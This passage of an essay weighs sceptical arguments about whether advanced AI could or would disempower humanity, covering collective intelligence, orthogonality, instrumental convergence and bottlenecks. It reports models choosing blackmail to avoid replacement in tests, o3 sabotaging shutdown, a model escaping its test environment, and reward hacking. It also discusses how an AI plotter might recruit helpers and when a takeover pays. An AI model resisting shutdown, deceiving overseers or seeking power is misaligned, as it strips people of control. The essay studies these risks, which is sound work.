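Chapman exaggerates how weak early humans were. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, write that people began to spread from Africa 60,000 years ago and had settled most of the world's major ecosystems, from rainforest to frozen tundra, by about 12,000 years ago. Chimpanzees never did anything comparable, nor did they develop farming or steam engines, though they had just as long as humans to do so. Chapman's history shows that human brains were not enough for great power, but they may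 still have been necessary.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, adds that the step from apes to modern humans can't happen again. He calls it a change from zero to one because people have science, and technology that improves from one generation to the next, while apes have neither.

This is another reason to think that people, who know some physics, economics and game theory, could foresee more of what an advanced AI might do than the chimp in the tree could foresee of human tools. But it is a poor reason to expect people to win. When European empires conquered much of the world, both sides had language, technology and culture that improved over time. They differed only in degree, but often by enough to decide the outcome.

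### Why isolated planners fail

In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, summer 2023), Adam Elkus objects to stories of AI takeover on the grounds that a conspirator needs other people to tell him the truth and do what he asks. His main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine, which Putin planned largely in secret with a small circle of advisers. He needed to know which Ukrainians would collaborate and which would fight, but informants, spies and senior officers each told their superiors what they wanted to hear.

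Elkus uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word "friction" for whatever goes wrong between a plan and its result. Other people cause most of it, and he complains that in stories of AI takeover only the humans suffer from it. People already interfere with the software that is supposed to manage them. Uber and Lyft drivers, for instance, worked together to raise prices by manipulating the companies' software. Elkus also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when American health authorities had enormous resources and still could not persuade much of the public to wear masks, which presumably takes less persuasion than taking over the world.

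Putin's failure in Ukraine is better evidence that leaders need accurate information than that they need obedience. His army invaded when he ordered it to, and he failed because he was wrong about what would happen next. An AI system might avoid some of his mistakes, since its copies could read millions of messages instead of relying on frightened subordinates. But it would still depend on people for facts that nobody had written down, and people could lie to it.

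The mask example is less convincing because health authorities needed nearly everyone to cooperate, whereas a plotter may need only a few helpers. Elkus mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that criminals already bribe and blackmail people purely over the internet. If an AI system approached a million people and only one in a thousand agreed to help, it would have a thousand helpers, but any of the 999,000 who refused might call the police. Elkus rightly admits that his objections do not "decisively refute" the scenarios, but they do show that a plan that depends on many people can go wrong in many ways, even if its author is brilliant.

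### Whether machines could share the human advantage

The evidence about groups comes almost entirely from creatures with similar brains. The volunteers who tied knots differed far less from one another in natural ability than any of them would from a superintelligence, so it is unsurprising that the number of teachers mattered more than ability. The result is weak evidence about how much a far larger difference in ability would matter.

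Culture also depends on intelligence, so it is a mistake to treat the two as rivals. Ants cooperate in huge numbers without developing science. People could build up knowledge over generations because they had the mental abilities to understand, remember and copy what others did. In Muthukrishna and Henrich's computer simulations, cumulative culture was more likely to begin among animals that were already good at learning alone, because they had something worth copying.

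Group life may in turn make individuals more intelligent. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo animals and found that Sumatran orang-utans, which are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, were better at solving problems. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, suggests that tool use, innovation and learning from others may all depend on the same general intelligence. If he is right, a machine with more of that intelligence could also be better at learning from human culture.

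AI systems already begin with much of that culture, because companies train them on so much human writing that a person couldn't read even a small fraction of it in a lifetime. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of the book *What Is Intelligence?*, describes them as "compressed distillations" of humanity's collective intelligence. A new AI system starts with knowledge of farming and mathematics, which took humans thousands of generations to develop. This head start makes it much harder to use Chapman's history to predict what machines can do.

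AI can't get all human knowledge from text, however. Henrich and Muthukrishna stress tacit knowledge, the kind that people acquire through apprenticeship and practice and can't put into a manual. They cite research showing that countries rarely succeed in a new industry unless they already have related ones, apparently because only people who have worked in those industries have the necessary skills. An AI system trained on every book about making computer chips might still need the engineers who know why a particular machine keeps failing. It also needs people to keep producing new knowledge, unless it can run experiments and learn from them itself.

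A machine would not necessarily have to work alone, either. Clearer Thinking's *Why don't chimps run the world?* (2023) attributes human power to intelligence, learning and coordination together, and raises the question of what would happen if AI became better at all three. Experiments on groups of AI agents are beginning to show how well machines coordinate with each other. A machine could also use existing human groups.

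Some people might side with an AI system, a possibility that Provine's word "superorganism" obscures by suggesting that all of humanity would be on one side. People cooperate best within their own groups, and Muthukrishna and Henrich note that competition between groups can lead people to favour insiders over outsiders. When Spain conquered the Aztec empire, most of the soldiers who besieged the capital were local people who hated Aztec rule. An AI system could similarly offer money, weapons or advice to one country or company that wanted to defeat another, and its allies might not know or care what it wanted in return.

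Elkus expects such helpers to be unreliable. "Hucksters looking to make a quick buck" would cheat a machine that tried to manipulate people, and the machine's opponents would have AI systems too. These difficulties are real, but human rulers and businesses also face them, and many stay powerful for decades despite corrupt officials, dishonest suppliers and competitors with equally good computers.

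## The case that intelligence brings no wish to dominate

People would need to stop a machine only if it were working against them, and many sceptics doubt that it would be. They can accept that AI will think better than people, and even that it could win a struggle with people, but they see no reason why it would start one. They reject the second claim in the chain, about conflicting aims.

### Dominance as a product of evolution

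In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker argues that people who fear subjugation by AI confuse intelligence with motivation. Humans can reason, but they also often want to dominate rivals and amass resources because they evolved by natural selection, a competitive process. He writes that people who expect AI to want the same things "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

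The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males, who are presumably just as intelligent, often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they had no need to develop even an instinct for survival.

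The elephant example supports Pinker's point well, since intelligence alone can't explain a difference between two equally intelligent sexes. But we can't infer from it what an AI system would want instead.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks that AI systems undergo a kind of natural selection. Companies and armed forces compete and keep the systems that serve them best, and he expects this process to make the surviving systems selfish. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* answers that dog breeding is a better comparison. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce and seldom choose the ones that bite, so most dogs are friendly. Developers, customers and regulators similarly decide which AI systems survive, and they mostly want helpful ones.

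The comparison with dogs is only partly reassuring. As the essay admits, dogs still bite occasionally after thousands of years of breeding, and cattle still struggle when people try to slaughter them. Breeders can also select only for behaviour they observe. Zador and LeCun's argument also leaves out the fact that language models learn from text written by people, whose motives did evolve, and that much of this text is about characters who want to survive and win. A system that imitates people well might copy some of their motives without having evolved any.

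Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, takes a more extreme view than Pinker. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, from July 2026, he argues that computers have no goals beyond their instructions. He expects even a superintelligent one to "sit there waiting for some input from us", and he calls any departure from its users' intentions a bug. In an October interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan likens chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, but he considers AI agents a different matter.

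Kaplan's use of the word "bug" is a weaker objection to the second claim than he suggests, because the claim requires only that a system tends towards results its makers did not intend, and a bug can cause that. Instructions also leave a great deal out. For example, someone who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to Rome doesn't add that it must not use a stranger's credit card.

### What both sides agree on

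Bostrom takes the danger far more seriously than Pinker does, but he agrees that intelligence doesn't determine goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, illustrates this with a machine that is as intelligent as you like but whose only goal is to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky, who pictures human minds as a tiny circle on a huge map of possible minds and warns against assuming that a machine would think like a person.

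Pinker and Bostrom agree on this point, but Pinker uses it to warn against assuming that a machine would be a tyrant, while Bostrom uses it to warn against assuming that it would be kind. If intelligence brings no wish to rule people, it also brings no wish to protect them, so the machine's makers have to supply that wish.

Pinker thinks they would manage this without much trouble. He says that stories about machines obeying orders too literally are self-refuting. In one, a machine floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. Such stories assume that people are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that the machine can rewire brains but can't understand a simple request.

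*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) offers some evidence for Pinker's view. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad gave this aim to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked whether it would consider doing the same. Its answer was no, on the grounds that the purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering.

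The answer shows that even an older language model understands what people mean by such a request. It is harder to infer from an answer to a question what a model would do with a real laboratory. Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation also weakens his argument here. A machine could understand exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else, just as a lawyer can understand the purpose of a tax law perfectly and still help a client get around it.

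### Power as a means to other goals

The main reply to Pinker is that a machine doesn't need to love power to seek it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro presented this thesis, known as instrumental convergence, at a conference in 2008. In the text of his talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he chose a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds harmless, and argued that the robot would resist being turned off unless it was designed very carefully.

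Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off. In Russell's version, a robot disables its off switch so that nothing can interfere with its errand. Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* quotes him as saying that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

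Neither robot fears death. Zador and LeCun may be right that AI lacks a survival instinct, but Omohundro's robot has a reason to survive even without one.

Bostrom lists five things that would help with a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and gathering resources. Gallow quotes Bostrom's example of a system that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations the system would still have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats, and people could be both a threat and a resource.

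Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* objects that this argument treats AI too much like a living organism, and that a properly designed system has goals that are conditional and under outside control. Omohundro's argument doesn't rely on biology, so the first objection doesn't apply to it, but the point about conditional goals is good. A robot with the goal "fetch the coffee unless someone switches you off" has no reason to disable the switch. It is hard, though, to make sure that a trained system has the second half of that goal.

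Some goals also give no reason to gather power. Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to hoard resources or invent new technology, the milk would arrive later. Instrumental convergence can therefore only be a claim about what most goals favour, and making that claim requires some way of counting goals.

### A theorem about staying on

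Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to clarify this dispute with mathematics, and cite Pinker, Zador and LeCun among the doubters. A small example shows the idea. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. We know nothing about its goals, so each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. The chance that it prefers to stay on is

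3 / (3 + 1) = 75%

If staying on led to 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99%. The agent in this example usually prefers to stay on because its favourite outcome is usually one it can reach only while on, not because it values survival for its own sake.

The theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't require every outcome to be equally likely to be the agent's favourite. An agent that gives "off" a score of 10 and the other three outcomes 5, 3 and 1 would let people switch it off. But only six of the 24 ways to assign those scores to the four outcomes put the 10 on "off". In the other 18, the agent prefers to stay on. Any four different scores would give the same result.

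The full theorem covers agents that make many choices in a row. Suppose the possible futures after one action include a copy of those after another, with only the labels changed. Then, under some technical conditions, the first action is best for at least as many arrangements of the scores as the second. Turner and colleagues use "most" goals in this sense, which doesn't take into account which goals engineers are likely to produce.

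They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a position *s*, they work out how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*))

Here *V*(*s*) is the total reward from the best available plan, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for the present position. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can no longer change it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

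In the small example, suppose each outcome lasts forever and has a random score between 0 and 1. The power of being off is then 1/2, the average of one random score. The power of being on with three choices is 3/4, the average of the highest of three random scores. The agent has more power when it stays on, even though staying on takes nothing from anyone.

Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible. They prove their results for agents that always choose the best possible action, and leave connecting the theory to real, trained systems to later work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, is a step in that direction because it extends the result to agents that don't always choose the best action.

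### What the theorem assumes about goals

The result depends on how one counts outcomes. Suppose someone divides "off" into nine outcomes, according to which of nine coloured lights glows on the machine afterwards. Then nine of the twelve outcomes involve being off, and a random agent prefers to be off 75% of the time.

Thorstad turns this into a dilemma. He imagines that engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going in. If that conclusion is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. Someone could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, but they would then no longer be relying on the number of outcomes, so they couldn't conclude much from the fact that "off" is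 only one outcome.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about trained goals by studying random ones. Suppose he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If someone shuffled these four values at random, he would prefer a crime three times in four, as often as the agent in the small example prefers to stay on. But his values came from his upbringing, not a random shuffle, so his preference for helping isn't luck. He thinks a superintelligent system, even with imperfect training, could reliably learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

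He is right that 75% is not a forecast about any real machine. But his comparison with upbringing assumes that training gives an AI good values about as reliably as growing up gives them to people. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses random goals to represent ignorance about what an agent wants. The theorem matters less as engineers get better at giving AI systems the goals they intend, but neither it nor the example of the old lady shows how good they are at this now.

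Gallow grants Bostrom's assumption that desires are random, but finds much less bias in the resulting choices than Bostrom expected. In a single choice between two actions, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. With more than two actions, or over a series of choices, he finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires and taking actions that lead to more choices later. He finds no general bias towards self-preservation, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

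The bias towards more choices resembles the one in Turner's theorem. Suppose there are five prizes, and a machine can take today's or wait for tomorrow's. Today's prize is its favourite one time in five, so it waits four times in five. Yet Gallow shows that a preference for more choices can differ from a wish to survive. In his example, the machine can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Playing opens up more possible plans, so a machine with random desires tends to prefer it, despite a one-in-six chance of death.

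The roulette example works because Gallow allows the machine's goals to include how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome. A machine whose only goal was more paperclips would have no reason to gamble unless gambling could produce more of them. Real AI systems could have goals of either kind, so his result weakens the general thesis but doesn't show that any particular system would be safe.

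Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent must protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that it need not, because an agent that has given up a goal no longer has that goal and so can't be failing to pursue it. Omohundro could answer that the chess robot still has the goal of playing chess when it decides whether to let someone reprogram it, and can predict that the change would lead to less chess.

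### From some power to domination

Even if more power would help with most goals, most agents might not seek much of it. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it. Thorstad adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He wants a little power, such as a monthly salary, but doesn't want to rule the world.

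Thorstad argues that the case for alarm requires an agent that wants power so much, and cares so little about the consequences, that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. He thinks the usual arguments fall well short of showing that AI would be like this. One can easily show that a machine might value something slightly too much, such as people drinking green tea, but such a machine would be unlikely to overthrow governments.

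Tarsney is more sympathetic and finds "a non-trivial grain of truth" in the thesis. He counts a position as more powerful if it gives an agent a wider range of control over how likely different outcomes are. When a new position offers everything the old one did and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than to refuse it. If the new position extends the agent's control in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

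But most real choices involve giving up some options to gain others, and then it may be impossible to say which position is more powerful. Tarsney proves this with an example that is easy to follow with four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, which leaves the others at one in six each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes would choose differently from an agent that likes only one:

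| Chance of an outcome the agent likes | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to a half |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | 100% | 83% |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

Without knowing which sort of agent it is, nobody can say which position it would prefer.

The thesis predicts more about an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome would rarely do better in another position. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents of the kind he studies, unless they would have to sacrifice a lot to seek it or can already expect to do very well without it.

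A simple calculation shows how much these exceptions matter. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if it cooperates with people and a 99% chance if it controls everything, and that a failed takeover leaves it with no chance at all. A takeover is worth attempting only if the probability of success is above

0.90 / 0.99 = 91%

If an AI has only a 10% chance of reaching its goal by cooperating, a takeover is worth attempting once its chance of success exceeds about 10%. An AI has little reason to risk a war with people if they would mostly help it achieve its goals, but much more if they would almost never allow those goals, and more still if it is likely to win. The claim that AI would act against people therefore depends partly on the claim that it would succeed.

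The calculation leaves out any objection the machine might have to harming people, and such an objection is what stops Thorstad from robbing a bank. Tarsney allows that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself, but replies that if we know nothing about its preferences, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power. His reply is fair under that assumption, but engineers do not choose an AI's preferences at random. They are trying to build AI that objects to harming people and does not enjoy seeking power.

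Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else, either. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody is worse off. People compete for power when they want different things and refuse to give way, and they would surely refuse if a machine wanted the land they live on.

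Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe and is unsure how much weight to give it. But he says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. A case for taking precautions requires much less than Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the "default outcome", which depends on a good deal more than instrumental convergence.

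### Unintended aims in existing systems

Gallow ends by calling for more research into what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything. Researchers already have many examples of systems that learned something other than what their makers intended. Thorstad describes an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, also learned to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

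These agents were very simple, and Thorstad argues that more capable systems with broader training are less likely to make such mistakes. He thinks no known example comes close to a misaligned goal that would lead a system to disempower humanity.

Experiments on language models in 2025 gave both sides some support. Anthropic put 16 models from several companies into fictional workplaces where they could read email and act on it. Models from every company sometimes chose harmful actions such as blackmail when nothing else would prevent their replacement or let them achieve their assigned goal. The situations were artificial and designed to leave the models few other choices, and Anthropic reported no such behaviour in real use.

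Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let a computer shut down before they had finished a set of mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the sabotage disappeared in this test when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. This suggests that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more, and counts against the idea that it wanted to survive for its own sake. The result fits Omohundro's argument better, since his robot stays on only to finish its work. It also supports the sceptics' hope that a clearly conditional goal can solve the problem.

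In July 2026 an OpenAI model left its closed test environment and gained access to the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Kaplan reads the incident as proof that AI has no goals of its own. OpenAI had disabled safeguards against this kind of behaviour and given the model an aggressive task, and once outside, the model only finished the task and reported its results. Someone who accepts instrumental convergence can read the same behaviour as a small example of it, since the model gained access to Hugging Face's systems because that was useful for the task, not out of hostility.

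Both readings fit what happened. Kaplan has a good case that the model was not rebelling, but Omohundro never said that a dangerous machine had to rebel. We can learn little about domination from the incident, because the task had an end and the model stopped when it got there. An agent with a goal it can never finish, such as making as much money as possible, would have no such stopping point.

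## The case that knowledge, experiments and institutions limit what intelligence can do

Even if a machine had a good reason to seek power, some sceptics doubt that better thinking would help it gain power as much as people expect. They can accept that AI will keep improving, but they argue that results also take facts, equipment, time and other people's consent, and that a highly intelligent mind can run short of these as easily as any other.

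Vinding argues in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* that some of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence", which many people define as the ability to reach goals but then use as if it meant mental ability alone. He imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would be no faster than the day before, and power stations would produce no more energy. People could start improving both, but they would have to begin with the machines they already had.

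### Observation and experiment

Pinker objected to a picture of superintelligence as "perfect omniscience", telling Alexander that an intelligent system can know only what observation and experiment reveal. Alexander's reply deals mainly with another of Pinker's claims, that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing. In 2022, GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added one. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 soon overcame them. Alexander also cites studies in which rats, primates and other animals that do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

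This is good evidence that general ability exists and can grow, but it doesn't show that intelligence can make up for missing observations. If nobody saw which of two identical twins left a room first, and neither left any trace, a detective can't work it out by being cleverer.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a broader attack on Bostrom's argument in an October 2016 talk with the same title as Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*. He argued, among other things, that children need years of contact with the world and other people before they become intelligent, and that a machine might not be much quicker. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* replies that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years will have had 100,000 visits, while Britain's National Health Service handles that many in about 3.6 hours. By this calculation, a system trained on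 one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of some 50,000 years of medical experience.

MIRI's calculation is a strong argument about observation but a weak one about experiments. The records cover only treatments that doctors chose to give, so they contain no results for a drug no one has tried. They can mislead even about familiar drugs, because doctors tend to give the strongest ones to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die anyway. To find out what a drug does, researchers usually have to give it to some patients at random and wait for the results.

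### Bottlenecks

Amdahl's law applies to faster thinking as well as to extra copies. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If thinking becomes 100 times faster, a project in which thinking takes 30% of the time goes only about 1.4 times as fast, and one in which it takes 90% goes about 9 times as fast.

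Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is an extreme case. The company settled on the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after trials on tens of thousands of people. The design took less than 1% of that time, so a machine that produced it instantly would have brought the vaccine forward by two days. (Scientists had done much of the thinking in earlier years, and a better thinker might have saved some of those.)

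A better thinker may also need fewer experiments, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, partly because it chooses them better. Suppose one bottle in a batch of 1,000 contains poison. Testing the bottles one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Mixing drops from half the bottles and testing the mixture rules out 500 bottles at once, and repeating this on the remaining bottles finds the poison in ten tests, a fiftyfold saving that comes entirely from thought. But a superintelligence would need ten tests too, because a yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of suspect bottles.

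Savings of this kind change the result of the formula a great deal. With thinking 100 times faster, the whole project speeds up as follows:

| Share of the project that is thinking | Other work unchanged | Other work cut by half | Other work cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 14 times |
| 90% | 9 times | 17 times | 53 times |

The bottleneck argument is strongest in fields where waiting and building are unavoidable. Mathematics is almost all thinking, which helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly there. We should not expect the same pace in medicine or in making weapons.

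Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses the Manhattan Project to argue that we should not expect one AI system somewhat smarter than a person to match what a whole society can do. Building the atomic bomb took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence. An AI system running as 100,000 copies would be a fairer comparison, but the copies would still have to obtain uranium.

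Some people expect AI to escape these limits by improving itself. Vinding replies in *When Machines Improve Machines*, a book excerpt, that if the number of programmers working on better software suddenly grew a millionfold, they would soon be held up by a shortage of chips and electricity. He argues elsewhere that most engines and power plants already reach 15% to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows. A machine at 40% can become at most 2.5 times as efficient, and one at 15% less than seven times. The argument is weaker for computers, which even Cegłowski accepts could improve for decades before they reach a physical limit. People can also build more power plants, but that takes time and requires the energy and machines available today.

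Vinding also quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who observes that Intel has long used its own chips to design faster ones. Naam says Intel's growth still slowed as the company got larger.

AI research may be different. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. According to the assessment, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and AI itself probably accounts for most of the current acceleration. Naam expected other forces to hold back this feedback, in which AI speeds up its own development. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, warn that most tests of this kind use tasks where success is easy to check. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected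 the resulting papers.

### Problems that are too easy or too hard

In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023), the political writer Richard Hanania argued that intelligence often has diminishing returns. Some problems are so easy that extra intelligence doesn't help, and someone who understands why 5 × 5 = 25 won't understand it better with another 60 IQ points. Extra intelligence also makes little difference when a problem is hard enough. A person with an IQ of 120 would probably say something more sensible about how America could bring democracy to China than a person with an IQ of 80, but Hanania isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything.

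He thinks people overrate intelligence because they focus mostly on the narrow band of things that some humans can do and others can't, such as graduating from college or making a discovery in physics. He says his confidence is low and calls himself a novice on AI. But a problem that no human has solved may need only a better thinker. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

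Grace divides tasks in a similar way but treats competition separately. She suggests that forks may already be 95% as good as a fork can be, so a superb designer could add little. In a contest, though, a player gains from being better than the opponent, however good both already are. Hanania gives this point too little weight, since overpowering people would be a contest. Grace adds that the advantage might not last, because a brilliant AI prosecutor would soon face a brilliant AI defence lawyer, and the courts might convict about as many people as before.

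Hanania also doubts that a machine could take over the world step by step. He argues that each step would be harder than the last, and that a system that can manipulate a few engineers may still fail to manipulate a state. Slow progress would also give people time to adjust and to build other AI systems to oppose it. He imagines the machine foreseeing these obstacles and deciding instead to make its company's paperclip factory more efficient, as its owners had asked.

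Hanania later said that the most important objections came from readers who thought killing people would be easier than controlling them. A system that wanted everyone dead would not have to understand the politics of California. They have a point, because much of his essay is about the difficulty of politics. But killing on that scale would still require materials, equipment and probably experiments, so those bottlenecks would remain.

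### The limits of prediction

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object in the universe, and so could see the future with the same certainty as the past. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson explain why even a superintelligence could not do this. No one can measure anything perfectly, and in chaotic systems such as the weather, measurement errors grow exponentially.

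If the error doubles at regular intervals, a forecast lasts for

doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

More computing extends forecasts only slightly because their range grows with the logarithm of the precision of the starting measurements. Making those measurements ten times as precise always adds about 3.3 doubling times, whether errors fall from a tenth to a hundredth or from a millionth to a ten-millionth. Heninger and Johnson say that detailed weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate, which they suggest is because computing power has grown exponentially while each further improvement is exponentially harder.

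Parts of the human brain can also behave chaotically. Heninger and Johnson think this may make some human behavior impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate. They admit that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

The best reply in the discussion below their article is that power depends more on steering events than on predicting them. People can't predict next month's weather, so they build roofs. A good pinball player doesn't need to know where the ball will be in a minute, because she keeps it where she can control it. A chaotic system is in a sense easy to influence, since tiny nudges have large effects. Another participant answered that the nudger has to keep watching and correcting, and that opponents who are also watching can undo the nudges with much less intelligence.

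Large groups of people are often easier to predict than individuals. A life insurer can't tell when a particular customer will die, but it makes steady profits because it knows roughly how many will die in a given year. Chaos would hurt an AI system most if its plan depended on single events, such as whether a particular guard checks a door.

Hanania doubts that a machine could practise for a takeover in a simulation, as chess programs practise chess. A simulated world is only a model of the real one, and he thinks a machine could not test the model without already controlling the world. He also points out that a society's complexity grows faster than its population, since three people form 3 pairs and six people form 15.

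He claims too much here. Forecasters check their models against the weather every day without controlling it, and a pollster can often predict an election from a thousand interviews without studying every pair of voters. But nobody can check a model of an AI takeover this way, because no AI takeover has happened.

### Cats, emus and hired help

Cegłowski's best-known examples are about getting others to obey. Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than his cat, but he could not have talked it into its carrier if it didn't want to go. Einstein could have tried to put a cat in a carrier by force, but force has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat would have scratched him. In the 1930s the Australian army went after emus with machine guns, and the birds scattered and survived.

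MIRI replies that Hawking could have hired someone. An AI system with an internet connection could also hire people, trade shares, rent computers and email staff. People are much easier to persuade than cats, because they understand speech and act on abstract ideas. MIRI adds that the more intelligent side does better the longer a conflict lasts. For example, humans once chased rats with clubs and now use traps, poison and birth control.

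MIRI has the better argument here, and the emu example supports it. The army had sent only a handful of soldiers with two machine guns. When the government offered bounties instead, hunters claimed more than 57,000 of them in six months of 1934. But the bounties worked because the government had money to offer and hunters trusted it to pay, so the episode also supports the view that power comes from institutions.

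Cegłowski also suggests that an AI might be as unambitious as his former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who spent his days smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. MIRI answers that companies earn money from systems that solve more problems and have no reason to build the perfect *World of Warcraft* player. It agrees that an AI with limited ambitions would be safer, but thinks engineers would have to work out how to build one.

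### Intelligence and success among people

The most intelligent people don't seem to hold much power, which suggests that intelligence doesn't reliably bring it. According to figures Grace cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world".

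Research on leaders suggests the same thing. In 2017 John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton published a study of 379 middle managers who had taken an intelligence test. Colleagues' ratings of the managers' leadership rose with IQ up to about 120, then fell. One possible explanation is that people find it hard to follow someone who thinks very differently from them. The study measured how the managers appeared to others, not what they achieved.

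Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer used tests that more than a million Swedish men had taken at 18 for military service. The typical chief executive of a large company ranked in about the top sixth for cognitive ability, roughly level with doctors, and in the top 5% for cognitive ability, height and personality combined. At least 50,000 men had a better combination of these traits, far more than the number of large companies in Sweden.

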